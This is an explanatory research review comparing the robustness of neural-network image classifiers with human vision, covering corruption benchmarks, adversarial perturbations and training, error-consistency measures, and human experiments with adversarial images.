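# Why neural networks are less robust than human vision, and whether simple priors can close the gap

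## What is being compared, and what a prior is

Robustness, in computer vision, is how accurate a system remains when images differ from the ones it learned from. Human vision is the usual standard. People can name the object in a photograph through snow, blur or coarse pixels, and changes too small to notice do not mislead them. Neural networks, the programs that now do most automatic image recognition, match people on ordinary photographs but have often failed on altered ones. Some researchers expect more training images to close the gap. Others have tried to build in a better starting assumption, or prior, usually one borrowed from human vision.

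Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioral Models of Human Visual Perception?*, restrict the comparison to core object recognition, the fast and effortless sorting of things into everyday classes such as cat, car or house. This leaves out other things people do by sight, including recognising individual faces, judging distances and steering their movements.

### The classifier and the eye

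An image classifier is a function that takes an image's pixels, computes a score for every class, and outputs the class with the highest score. A digital colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (the brightness of red, green and blue), and each is a whole number from 0 to 255. Images in CIFAR-10, a small benchmark with ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. Images from ImageNet, the standard large benchmark with 1,000 classes, commonly enter a network as 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers.

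In a neural network, the function consists of many simple units joined by adjustable weights. During training, an algorithm runs labelled images through the network, computes a loss (a number that grows as the answers get worse) and changes the weights slightly to lower it. It repeats this many thousands of times. The method became dominant in the field in 2012, when a network called AlexNet, trained on 1.2 million images, cut the error rate in the annual ImageNet competition from 25.8% the year before to 16.4%.

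Convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP recur in the research. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole image, so a filter responds to the same pattern wherever it appears. Later layers combine the filter outputs into responses to larger and more complex patterns. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and, at each layer, updates its description of each patch with information from all the others. It has fewer built-in assumptions than a convolutional network about which parts of an image belong together, so it has to learn more of this from data. CLIP is a training method, not an architecture. An image network and a text network learn from captioned pictures to give matching pictures and texts similar lists of numbers. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes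 classifying an image with CLIP by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and choosing the closest.

In human vision, the cornea and lens focus light on the retina imperfectly, so the finest detail is lost before any cell responds. Photoreceptors in the retina turn the light into electrical signals. They are packed most densely in the fovea, a small central area, so sharpness falls steeply towards the edge of view. Other retinal cells compare each spot with its surroundings and pass on mainly differences in brightness. The optic nerve carries these signals, through a relay in the thalamus, to V1, the first visual area of the cortex, where many neurons respond to edges of one orientation and one level of detail at one place in the scene. From V1, a chain of areas called the ventral stream leads to the inferior temporal cortex, or IT, where neurons respond to complex shapes and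 whole objects and tolerate changes in position and size. Signals also travel backwards along this chain, unlike in a standard network. Experimenters who want a fair comparison therefore flash each image for about 200 milliseconds and immediately cover it with a noise pattern, to leave as little time as possible for feedback.

### Three kinds of test

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is tested on. The shift is natural when the test images are unmodified photographs from another source. For example, ImageNetV2 is a second test set collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure, and ObjectNet shows familiar objects in a variety of scenes. People do about equally well on ImageNetV2 and on the original test set. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues,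 2020) tested 78 ordinary ImageNet models, and all of them did worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original.

A raw score on shifted images can mislead, because a better classifier tends to score higher on everything. Taori and colleagues give the case of one model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher score on the shifted images, yet the first loses far less. Their remedy is to fit a curve β through the results of ordinary models, predicting shifted accuracy from standard accuracy, and to credit a model only with what it achieves above the curve:

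ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_standard(f))

This quantity is called effective robustness. A method that raises both accuracies along the curve improves the classifier without increasing its effective robustness.

Corruptions are distortions that an experimenter adds to existing images without reference to any particular model. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard set, which applies 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to ImageNet test images, each at five levels of severity. The score is an average across types and severities, so a network can do well overall and still fail on particular images.

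An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a model give a wrong answer. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets each of a pixel's three color values move up or down by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the full range. An orange pixel with red 200, green 120 and blue 40 may end up with red between 192 and 208, green between 112 and 128, and blue between 32 and 48, and it still looks orange. The usual budget for ImageNet is half as large, 4/255. Some tests limit the total size of the change (its Euclidean length) instead of the change to each value, and the two kinds of budget are not comparable.

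Changes this small do serious damage because the attacker chooses them all together. Suppose a score were a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, with weights of equal size. Random changes of plus or minus ε would mostly cancel, typically moving the score by about √3,072, or 55, times the effect of a single change. An attacker who chooses the sign of each change so that they all push the score in the same direction moves it by 3,072 times that effect. Real networks are not plain sums, but they also have a gap between typical and worst-case damage. In an example from Wichmann and Geirhos, a standard network classifies a photograph of bananas as an African crocodile after changes of at most 1% of the brightness range.

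Robust accuracy is the share of test images that no perturbation within the budget causes the model to misclassify. Nobody can check this directly, because at 8/255 each number in an image can take up to 17 values, and the number of allowed versions of one CIFAR-10 image has nearly 3,800 digits. Instead, researchers run the strongest attacks available and report the share of images still classified correctly. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, since a better attack might fool the model on more images. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, uses a fixed ensemble of attacks called AutoAttack so that its entries are comparable.

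The numbers can be stark. One ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues examined has 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% robust accuracy.

### Adversarial training

The main defence is adversarial training, which means training a network on perturbed images computed against it during training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form, as a problem with one optimisation inside another:

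min over θ of the average, over images x with labels y, of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, L for the loss and S for the set of allowed perturbations. The inner part is the attack. It starts from a random point within the budget, computes whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, takes a small step in that direction, pulls back any value that has left the budget, and repeats. The outer part is ordinary training on the perturbed images with their original labels. If the worst-case loss is small, no perturbation in S will fool the network, but one outside S might.

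In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this kind of attack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reports that the most robust of 98 models catalogued at 8/255, published up to 2024, reaches 75.28% accuracy under attack and 93.6% on clean images. The attacks differ, so the two robust accuracies are only roughly comparable. Where Bunzel could find a published result for exactly the same architecture without adversarial training, the robust models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on clean images.

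### Why training data do not settle what a network learns

Suppose that every cow in a training set stands on grass and no other animal does. The rules "has the shape of a cow" and "has a green background" then both give the right answer on every training image, so they have the same loss. More photographs of the same kind, or a test set drawn from the same source, will not separate them. The rules give different answers only on images that break the pattern, such as a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) reports that networks get this sort of image wrong.

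In this report, a prior is whatever makes a learner favour one rule over others that fit the training data equally well. Machine-learning researchers also call this an inductive bias. A prior in Bayesian statistics is an explicit probability distribution over hypotheses, but a neural network's prior is mostly implicit, and often nobody chose it.

In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network, in which every unit connects to every pixel, to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network could have separated them by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by location. It learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the objects moved. The architecture of a convolutional network, whose filters ignore position, would have excluded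 the location rule even with the same images and labels.

Smaller design choices can also change what a network learns. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes training on collages that paired a handwritten digit with a photograph, either of which was enough to predict the label. Changing only the activation function, the formula each unit uses to turn its input into an output, affected which of the two the network learned to use. Even so, accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on unambiguous examples.

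In real data, unlike in the cow example, a few cows do stand on beaches, so the shape rule fits slightly better. That slight advantage may not be enough to make a network use the shape rule. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and Fel (2023) generated datasets with two features, one more predictive and the other more available, meaning easier for the network to pick up. Linear models were relatively unbiased, but networks with just one hidden layer of nonlinear units relied too heavily on the available feature. A network's built-in preferences can therefore outweigh evidence, as well as decide between rules that fit the data equally well.

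### Where a prior enters, and what makes it simple

The most familiar place for a prior is the architecture, as with the filters of a convolutional network. Image preprocessing is another. If every image is blurred before it reaches the network, the network can't use rules that depend on fine detail. The training objective can hold a prior too. Under the usual classification loss, a network learns little more once it has found one sufficient cue, and Geirhos and colleagues cite a modified loss that forces it to use the other cues. The order of training can also favour one rule, for instance if a network trains on blurred images first and has to build on what it learned from them when it moves to sharp ones. Geirhos and colleagues add the optimisation method and the training data to the list. If an experimenter pastes cows onto beaches, for example, the green-background rule no longer fits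 the data.

In this report, a simple prior has few settings, which are fixed in advance, and is defined without reference to the distortions used in the test. A blur of one chosen width is an example. Training on fog and snow before a test on fog and snow does not meet this definition, and Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage it on their benchmark for that reason. In experiments that Wichmann and Geirhos review, networks trained on a distortion beat people on it but gained little or nothing on others. Adversarial training also fails to meet the definition, since it uses the same kind of attack as the test. Researchers can easily break the requirement to fix settings in advance without noticing. For example, a researcher who tries ten blur widths and reports the one with the best test score has fitted the prior to the test.

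### Three outcomes that can come apart

A prior might improve a network's accuracy under distribution shift (including corruptions), its adversarial robustness, or its agreement with human responses. Researchers measure that agreement partly by checking whether networks and people get the same images wrong. Improvement on one of these is weak evidence of improvement on the others. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial distortions often carried over little or not at all to natural shifts. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier proofs that a network can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to adversarial attack, which is consistent with the arithmetic of random and chosen changes above.

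A model can score above the curve for ordinary models and still be less accurate than an undefended one. On a test of small changes between neighbouring video frames, the adversarially trained models in Taori and colleagues' collection were on average 6.7 points above that curve. Yet adversarially trained versions of one common architecture were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same architecture without the defence, because they had lost more accuracy overall than the extra stability made up for. Wichmann and Geirhos also report that some networks with near-human accuracy on distorted images still make markedly different errors from people. Anyone claiming that a prior makes networks "more human" or "more robust" therefore needs to specify which of these measures it improved and how much the others got worse.

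### Why alignment researchers take an interest

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a "prototypical warmup problem" for it. Stanislav Fort, one of the three and the designer of a classifier that views each image at several resolutions at once, develops this analogy further. People have a function from images to meanings that they can use but cannot write down, so engineers teach it to a machine through labelled examples. The machine's copy matches the original on almost every input anyone happens to check, but it fails on inputs that are nearly impossible to hit by chance and easy to find by deliberate search. Fort expects the same pattern when the function is human values. Ordinary test sets would then miss the failures, and patching them one at a time, as he thinks adversarial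 training does, would never finish. Vision has agreed labels, a precise limit on how much an image may be altered, and public benchmarks, and Fort considers it the more constrained problem and probably much the easier one. The analogy therefore supports pessimism better than optimism, because a lasting failure in vision would be a bad sign for alignment in general, while a solution might depend on exactly the features that human values lack.

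## How people and networks recognise distorted images

Much of the evidence on how people and networks compare at recognising distorted images comes from one experimental design. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) used it to test both on twelve kinds of distortion, and later studies have repeated it, modified it or reanalysed its data. The accuracy gap found in 2018 has since largely closed. People and networks still tend to fail on different images, although the size of that difference is harder to measure than published rankings suggest.

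### The standard experiment

A participant sits at a calibrated screen in a laboratory. A photograph, usually distorted, appears for 200 milliseconds, and a noise pattern then covers it for another 200. The participant clicks on one of 16 icons for everyday classes such as dog, chair, truck and knife. Each class is equally common, so guessing gives an accuracy of 6.25%.

The network receives the same image. If it was trained on ImageNet, it assigns a probability to each of 1,000 classes, including over a hundred breeds of dog, whereas most people would just say "dog". The experimenters therefore add up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes within each everyday class, and take the everyday class with the largest total as the network's answer. If a network gives 20% to each of two dog breeds and 30% to one type of truck, its answer counts as "dog", with a total of 40%, even though the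 truck was the most probable single class.

The short display and the noise pattern limit feedback between visual areas in the brain, though no display can prevent it entirely. Standard networks lack this feedback. Two hundred milliseconds also gives people time for only about one glance, so they can't inspect a second part of the image.

The human scores therefore understate what people can do. Someone who can't make out an object in ordinary life looks again, moves closer or thinks about what it might be. A network that matches the participants has only matched human vision at a glance. The test also offers only 16 classes, so it doesn't test fine distinctions, and both people and networks can pick the right answer from a vague outline.

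### How the gap in accuracy closed

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues collected 82,880 human trials, with five or six people in most of the twelve experiments, and compared the results with those of three leading convolutional networks. Removing or altering the colours affected people and networks about equally. People were more accurate on every other distortion. The gap was small for low contrast and much larger for noise, blur, rotation and high-pass filtering, which keeps only the fine detail. As the images got worse, the networks also increasingly favoured certain classes. One of them, ResNet-152, classified nearly every image with strong noise as a bottle, while people still used all 16 classes about equally often.

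To test whether training on distorted images helps, Geirhos and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-50, a common network architecture, on one distortion each. Every copy beat people by a large margin on its own distortion, but on the others it gained little and sometimes got worse. This was clearest with uniform noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The two look much alike to people, yet a network trained on either one performed close to chance on the other. Training on more varied images did not solve the problem. Networks trained on eight kinds of image at once, with one type of noise left out, reached only 11% to 14% accuracy on the missing type, while a network trained directly on it exceeded 70%.

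This failure is a large part of the case for seeking a prior. Nobody can train a network on every possible distortion, yet the human results show that a single visual system can cope with many of them. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their participants had certainly never seen some of the exact manipulations before. But people grow up with rain, fog, dim light and dirty windows, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that experience from that of a built-in preference.

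Three years later the ranking looked different. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 90 people over 85,120 trials on 17 sets of images. Twelve sets reused the earlier types of distortion at graded strengths. The other five were sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, photographs restyled as paintings, and images with the shape of one object and the texture of another. They also tested 52 networks, including 24 standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and others that differed in architecture, training objective or amount of training data.

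Averaged over all 17 sets, two networks were more accurate than the participants: a large vision transformer trained on 14 million images, and Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on 300 million. CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, came just below the human average. Changing the training objective alone had little effect. Eight networks trained on ImageNet without labels did about as well as ordinary ones trained with labels. The leading networks had generally seen far more images, which may explain their accuracy. Some of those images may also have already contained noise, blur and other distortions from the test.

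### Measuring whether two observers make the same errors

In the 2018 experiments different people saw different images, so only their accuracies could be compared with those of networks. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues showed the same images to several people, and could therefore ask whether a network fails on the images that people find hard. They used error consistency, a measure of how far two observers agree on which images they get right and wrong, beyond the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce:

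κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong, even if one wrongly says "cat" and the other "oven". Expected agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), the rate at which observers with accuracies a and b would agree if their errors were unrelated. A κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images, 0 means that they agree as often as chance predicts, and a negative value means that they agree less often than chance predicts.

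Suppose a person gets 90 of 100 images right and a network gets 80 right. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 72 images (0.9 × 0.8) and both wrong on 2 (0.1 × 0.2), so the expected agreement is 0.74. If they actually agree on 82 images, 76 that both get right and 6 that both get wrong, then κ = (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.31.

The κ of 0.31 is half the maximum that these two observers' accuracies allow. The network makes ten more errors than the person, so they must disagree on at least ten images. Their agreement therefore can't exceed 0.90, which limits κ to about 0.62. If one observer makes no errors, κ is 0 regardless of how accurate the other is.

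By this measure, people in 2021 still agreed with one another more than any network agreed with them, and CLIP came closest. Accuracy was a poor predictor of agreement with people. Noisy Student, the most accurate of the 52 networks, had the eighth-lowest κ with people. One adversarially trained network had the tenth-lowest accuracy but the fifth-highest κ. Most networks agreed with each other about which images were hard, even when their training methods were very different.

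### How much noise the measure contains

Rankings of this kind need error bars, which the original studies did not report. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) calculated them in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* by bootstrapping. They drew trials at random from the recorded ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculated κ, doing this thousands of times to see how much it varied. In simulations with 400 trials, the range covering 95% of the results was about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference between people and networks in the 2021 data. Conditions in that dataset have 160 to 640 images each.

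The main finding, that people agree with each other more than networks agree with people, held after averaging over many conditions to reduce noise. The order of the networks is much less certain, because the intervals of neighbouring networks overlapped. Klein and colleagues found the same problem in Brain-Score, a public platform that ranks networks by their similarity to the brain and to human behaviour. CLIP came first there too, but any of the top ten networks could have been second. A new architecture that ranks a few places higher may therefore be no more similar to humans.

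The ceiling on κ causes a separate problem. Two people usually have similar accuracies, but a person and a network may have very different ones, so κ has more room to be high between people. Some of the gap in κ may therefore come from differences in accuracy that the formula fails to remove. Klein and colleagues still think the gap is probably real, and they offer an interpretation of κ that shows the problem. In it, one observer copies the other's result, right or wrong, on a fixed share of images and answers independently on the rest. If the two accuracies are equal, κ is that share; otherwise, it is the share multiplied by a factor that depends on the mismatch. In the example above, a κ of 0.31 would require either the network to copy the person on 44% of images or the person to copy the network on only 25%.

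The factor disappears when the people being copied are right exactly half the time. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend images of that difficulty for comparing networks with unequal accuracies. For general use, they recommend a looser standard of at least 1,000 trials per observer, with accuracy near 75% and no higher than 90%.

### LAION-C: distortions that the web does not supply

Large networks now learn from images collected across the web, many of them already noisy, blurred or badly compressed. A high score on ImageNet-C, the standard set of corruptions from Hendrycks and Dietterich, may therefore reflect familiarity with such distortions. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset with six distortions designed to be rare even in LAION, a very large web collection. The new dataset was much further from LAION (about 70) than ImageNet-C was (about 40) on a measure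 of the distance between image collections.

Two of the distortions cover parts of the object, hiding over 90% of it at full strength. "Stickers" pastes on up to 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs, and "geometric shapes" adds up to 1,000 circles, squares and stars. "Mosaic" replaces every tile of the image with a different photograph of similar average colour. "Vertical lines" redraws the image as short strokes, and "glitched" shifts blocks of the image sideways and separates the colours. "Luminance checkerboard" makes neighbouring squares much brighter or darker. Each distortion has five strengths, which Li and colleagues set so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer performed at chance at the strongest. Overall averages therefore depend partly on this choice.

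Nineteen students each classified 600 images into 16 classes, for a total of 11,400 trials, and earned a bonus for high accuracy. The classes differed somewhat from those in the earlier experiments, and the students saw each image for 2.5 seconds instead of 200 milliseconds. They had time to move their eyes and reconsider, so a short exposure can't explain their errors.

The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over the five strengths. ResNet-50 represents the older convolutional networks. EVA02-L is a large vision transformer that learned partly by filling in hidden regions of images.

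| Distortion | Average participant | Best participant | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 28.0 | 53.6 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 18.8 | 58.2 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 20.8 | 78.2 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 23.4 | 93.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 21.2 | 76.4 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 7.0 | 40.6 |
| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 19.9 | 66.8 |

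EVA02-L beat the average participant on all six distortions and the best participant on four. Each person saw only two distortions, so the "best participant" in the bottom row is a composite of several people. A related network, EVA-G, had the highest overall score, 67.5%. Two general-purpose chat models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2%, between the average and the best participant. People kept a small lead on mosaics and outperformed every network at the strongest level of vertical lines.

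This is good evidence that the best networks do more than recall distortions from their training. Li and colleagues had also picked distortions that gave networks trouble in early tests, which should have counted against the networks. The networks' largest leads need more caution, however. Practice at filling in hidden regions resembles recognising an object behind stickers or shapes, and Li and colleagues suggest it as a possible reason for the networks' success there. They also suspect that networks use the background that remains visible, because the strongest distortions hide almost all of the object. The distorted images do contain usable information, since training on the six distortions themselves raised one vision transformer's accuracy from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines.

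LAION-C is less informative about agreement in errors. The highest κ between networks and people was about 0.45, similar to the values in 2021, and Li and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy has not made networks more human-like. But only one person viewed each image, so nobody knows how far two people would agree on these images. Also, a network with EVA-G's overall accuracy could not have reached a κ above about 0.6 with the average participant.

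### Errors at different levels of difficulty

The scale of a distortion is arbitrary. A blur setting of 5 and a noise setting of 5 have nothing in common, and an average over all settings mixes easy images with unrecognisable ones. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, put the distortions in the 2021 dataset on a common scale based on how much they harm human accuracy:

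Δ = (mean for distorted images − mean for undistorted images) / standard deviation for undistorted images

The means are averages of human accuracies converted to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. This conversion spreads out values near 0% and 100%. For example, if people average 95% on clean images with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, a distortion that lowers their average to 73% has a Δ of about −3.9. Xu and colleagues then sorted 65 combinations of distortion and strength, along with the undistorted images, into four groups: about as easy as clean images, moderately hard ("near"), very hard ("far") and extreme. People performed at chance in the extreme group, so Xu and colleagues excluded it from the comparison with networks, since errors aren't worth comparing when both observers are guessing.

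Besides κ, they measured how often two observers who are both wrong choose the same wrong class. Difficulty affected human errors more than the type of distortion did. People tended to misclassify the same images and often gave the same wrong answer when the images were moderately hard, but their errors differed more from person to person when the images were very hard.

The ranking of networks by their similarity to people also changed with difficulty. On moderately hard images, convolutional networks and vision-language models such as CLIP resembled people more than vision transformers did, even though the transformers were often more accurate. On very hard images, vision transformers and vision-language models both resembled people more than convolutional networks did. The convolutional networks' κ with people fell almost to zero under strong blur and uniform noise. At both difficulty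 levels, people agreed with each other much more than any network agreed with them.

A claim that one architecture is "more human" may therefore hold only for images of a certain difficulty. The drop for convolutional networks may also partly reflect low accuracy. Xu and colleagues matched the conditions by how difficult they were for people, so the networks' accuracy could still differ, and a network that fails on most images gets a low κ almost automatically. They also leave open whether the differences come from architecture or training. The vision-language models had learned from captions as well as images, so the comparison does not isolate a single prior.

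### Which class gets mistaken for which

Error consistency does not take into account which wrong answers an observer gave. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) studied these answers in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, using the 2018 data. If an observer labels 10% of distorted cat images as dogs but only 4% of distorted dog images as cats, that pair of classes has an asymmetry of 6 percentage points. The 16 classes form 120 pairs. Caglar and colleagues calculated the share of pairs with any asymmetry, which they call breadth, and the average asymmetry among those pairs, which they call strength.

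People had asymmetries in more pairs than networks did (71% against 54%), but theirs were smaller, averaging 4.2 points against 14.1. People make many slight confusions, while networks tend to concentrate their errors in a few classes, as ResNet-152 did with bottles. The favoured class usually changes from one distortion to the next, so the networks do not have a single default answer.

Some kinds of training on distorted images changed this pattern. Networks trained on a single distortion or on a mixture of noises had asymmetries that averaged 2.5 to 3.0 points, smaller than in people, and had them in only 50% to 58% of pairs. Their total asymmetry was similar to that of people, but it was distributed differently across pairs. Another group of distortion-trained networks remained more asymmetric overall than people. Fifteen more recent networks also had fewer but stronger asymmetries than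 people, including CLIP and others that rank as most human-like on error consistency. When Caglar and colleagues pooled the strengths of each distortion, these networks had asymmetries in 50% of pairs, compared with 92% for people.

Breadth is a less reliable measure than strength because it counts any difference between the two directions, however small. It therefore rises with the number of trials and errors, which is why single participants had lower breadth than the pooled group. Individual participants' strength averaged between 2.4 and 4.3 points, far below the 12.1 to 15.4 points of the standard networks and the more asymmetric group of distortion-trained networks in the same data.

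Caglar and colleagues also examined whether the pattern of errors is related to how well a system generalises. They treated each observer as a noisy channel from the true class to the answer, and estimated how much information about the class must get through to keep errors at a given level. In simulations at equal accuracy, widely spread confusions preserved more of the distinctions between classes than concentrated ones. In the real data, however, accuracy accounted for most of the link between asymmetry and these estimates. The difference in error patterns is well supported, but the evidence that it affects generalisation comes mainly from simulations.

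### Whether benchmarks test explanations

All of these studies judge networks by how closely their responses resemble human ones. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, object that such scores do not test hypotheses about mechanism. A benchmark collects responses to many images without isolating the features that produced them. In most photographs an object's shape is correlated with its texture and surroundings, so a network that relies on texture could predict the responses of people who rely on shape. Xu and colleagues raise this possibility for the convolutional networks that resembled people on moderately hard images. Bowers and colleagues prefer experiments that vary one factor at a time to test a stated explanation, as psychologists do. They argue that networks account for almost none of the findings from such experiments.

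The journal published replies alongside the article. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Not a Single Hypothesis but a Language for Expressing Computational Hypotheses*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) argue that a network's failure is evidence against that network, not the whole approach. Unlike most verbal theories of vision, each network makes a testable prediction for any image, including those designed for psychology experiments. In *Let's Move Forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) defend shared benchmarks as the way to compare rival models and describe plans to add more kinds of human data to Brain-Score.

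Blurring a photograph by a known amount is a controlled manipulation, and the failure of networks to transfer from one type of noise to another is specific evidence about what they learned. Much of this information is lost when researchers average 17 experiments into a single rank. An improvement in rank therefore does not show that a prior works for the intended reason. To test that, researchers need a further experiment that removes or alters the feature the prior is meant to favour and checks whether the advantage disappears.

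## How people and networks respond to adversarial perturbations

Unlike blur and noise, which are the same for every observer, an adversarial perturbation is computed to make a particular network misclassify an image. People who look at the altered image usually see the original object and perhaps some faint noise. This contrast is the main evidence for the common claim that human vision is robust and network vision is not, but the comparison is uneven because nobody can compute a perturbation against a person's brain in the same way.

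### What the comparison leaves out

The usual attack needs the network's weights. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that nobody has similar access to a brain. Experimenters instead use a transfer attack, in which they compute a perturbation against networks and show the result to people. Transfer attacks often fail even between networks. Elsayed and colleagues' perturbations, computed against ten networks, fooled two others 57% to 89% of the time.

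The evidence therefore shows only that people withstand small perturbations computed against ordinary networks. Nobody knows whether they would withstand the worst perturbation within the same size limit, so there is no human equivalent of a network's robust accuracy to compare it with. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) cites a suggestion by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte that biological visual systems may also have adversarial weaknesses, which stay hidden because experimenters can't easily target an individual observer. A fairer comparison would use transfer attacks on both people and networks, testing people alongside networks that weren't used to compute the perturbation.

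### Perturbed images seen for a moment

Elsayed and colleagues designed their perturbations to transfer to people. They computed each one against ten convolutional networks at once, because a pattern that fools many networks is more likely to fool another observer. They also gave the networks an input layer that blurs an image towards its edges, as the eye does. They let each pixel change by up to 32 of the 255 brightness levels, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10 and eight times the usual limit for ImageNet. The changes were visible, but people with unlimited time generally still named the original class.

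The 38 participants saw each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of noise patterns, and chose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. In a control condition, the experimenters turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the image, which keeps the amount and texture of the added pattern but breaks its alignment with the object. The upside-down perturbation changed the two test networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images.

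Most participants did worse with the aligned perturbation than with the flipped one: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for the vegetables. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, in which the aligned perturbation raised the error rate by an average of 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

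To test whether perturbations do this only by covering up useful detail, Elsayed and colleagues showed participants pictures that belonged to neither of the two classes they had to choose between. For example, participants had to label an airplane perturbed towards "dog" as either a cat or a dog. They picked the targeted class more than half the time in all three pairs of classes, so the perturbation carried some information about the class.

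The effect mostly disappears when people have time to look. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. Feedback between brain areas, which takes time, may make people more robust. Alternatively, people with unlimited time may be just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that can't be found using networks without feedback. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Small shifts in choice with unlimited time

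Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and cut the perturbation budget to between 2 and 16 levels, the range that machine-learning researchers normally use. They showed participants two perturbed versions of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. Both versions contained the same object, so participants could not choose between them based on the object alone.

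Three experiments of this kind each tested nearly 400 people. In one, people compared a cat picture made more cat-like for networks with the same picture made less cat-like. One picture might look more cat-like simply because it was sharper, so another experiment compared a perturbation with its mirror image. The most convincing experiment used two perturbations of one photograph, each aimed at a different class, and varied which class people were asked about. People's choices changed with the question even though the pair stayed the same, which overall sharpness or distortion can't explain. The drawback is that the questions were strange, such as which of two pictures of an omelette looks more like a cat.

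In the experiment on more and less typical pictures, people chose the networks' favoured version 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance, and in the other two experiments 5 to 7 points more often. Even a budget of 2 levels had a reliable effect. At that budget, in the experiment with two target classes, people followed the perturbation on 52% of trials, while a network that had played no part in computing it did so on 85.3% (chance is 50% for both). The gap between people and networks is therefore very large even when the attacker has the same access to both. When participants had to classify a single perturbed image, they made few errors even at 16 levels.

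Another experiment compared perturbations from two networks of nearly equal accuracy, one convolutional and one built on attention, which vision transformers use to exchange information across the image. People more often judged the attention network's images to be closer to the target class. That network's perturbations contained more edges, and in a separate test it relied slightly more on shape (46.9% against 41.7%). These results hint that edges matter to people, but they are weaker evidence for either architecture because the experiment included only one network of each kind.

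### Guessing what a network saw

Some images that fool networks don't resemble any object at first sight, but networks confidently assign them to a class. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people could identify the class a network had chosen. They ran eight online experiments with 1,800 people in total. Most participants were told that a machine had labeled each picture and were asked to guess the label.

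In the experiment with the clearest result, participants saw 48 abstract patterns and chose between the network's label and a label taken at random from the other patterns. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. The task became harder when the alternative was the network's second-ranked label, such as "pretzel" for a round golden blob that the network labeled "bagel". Agreement was then above chance for 71% of the patterns, down from 94%. In another version, participants answered "What is this?" by choosing from all 48 labels, and agreement was above chance for 81% of the patterns. Other experiments found similar agreement on altered handwritten digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and objects with misleading surface textures.

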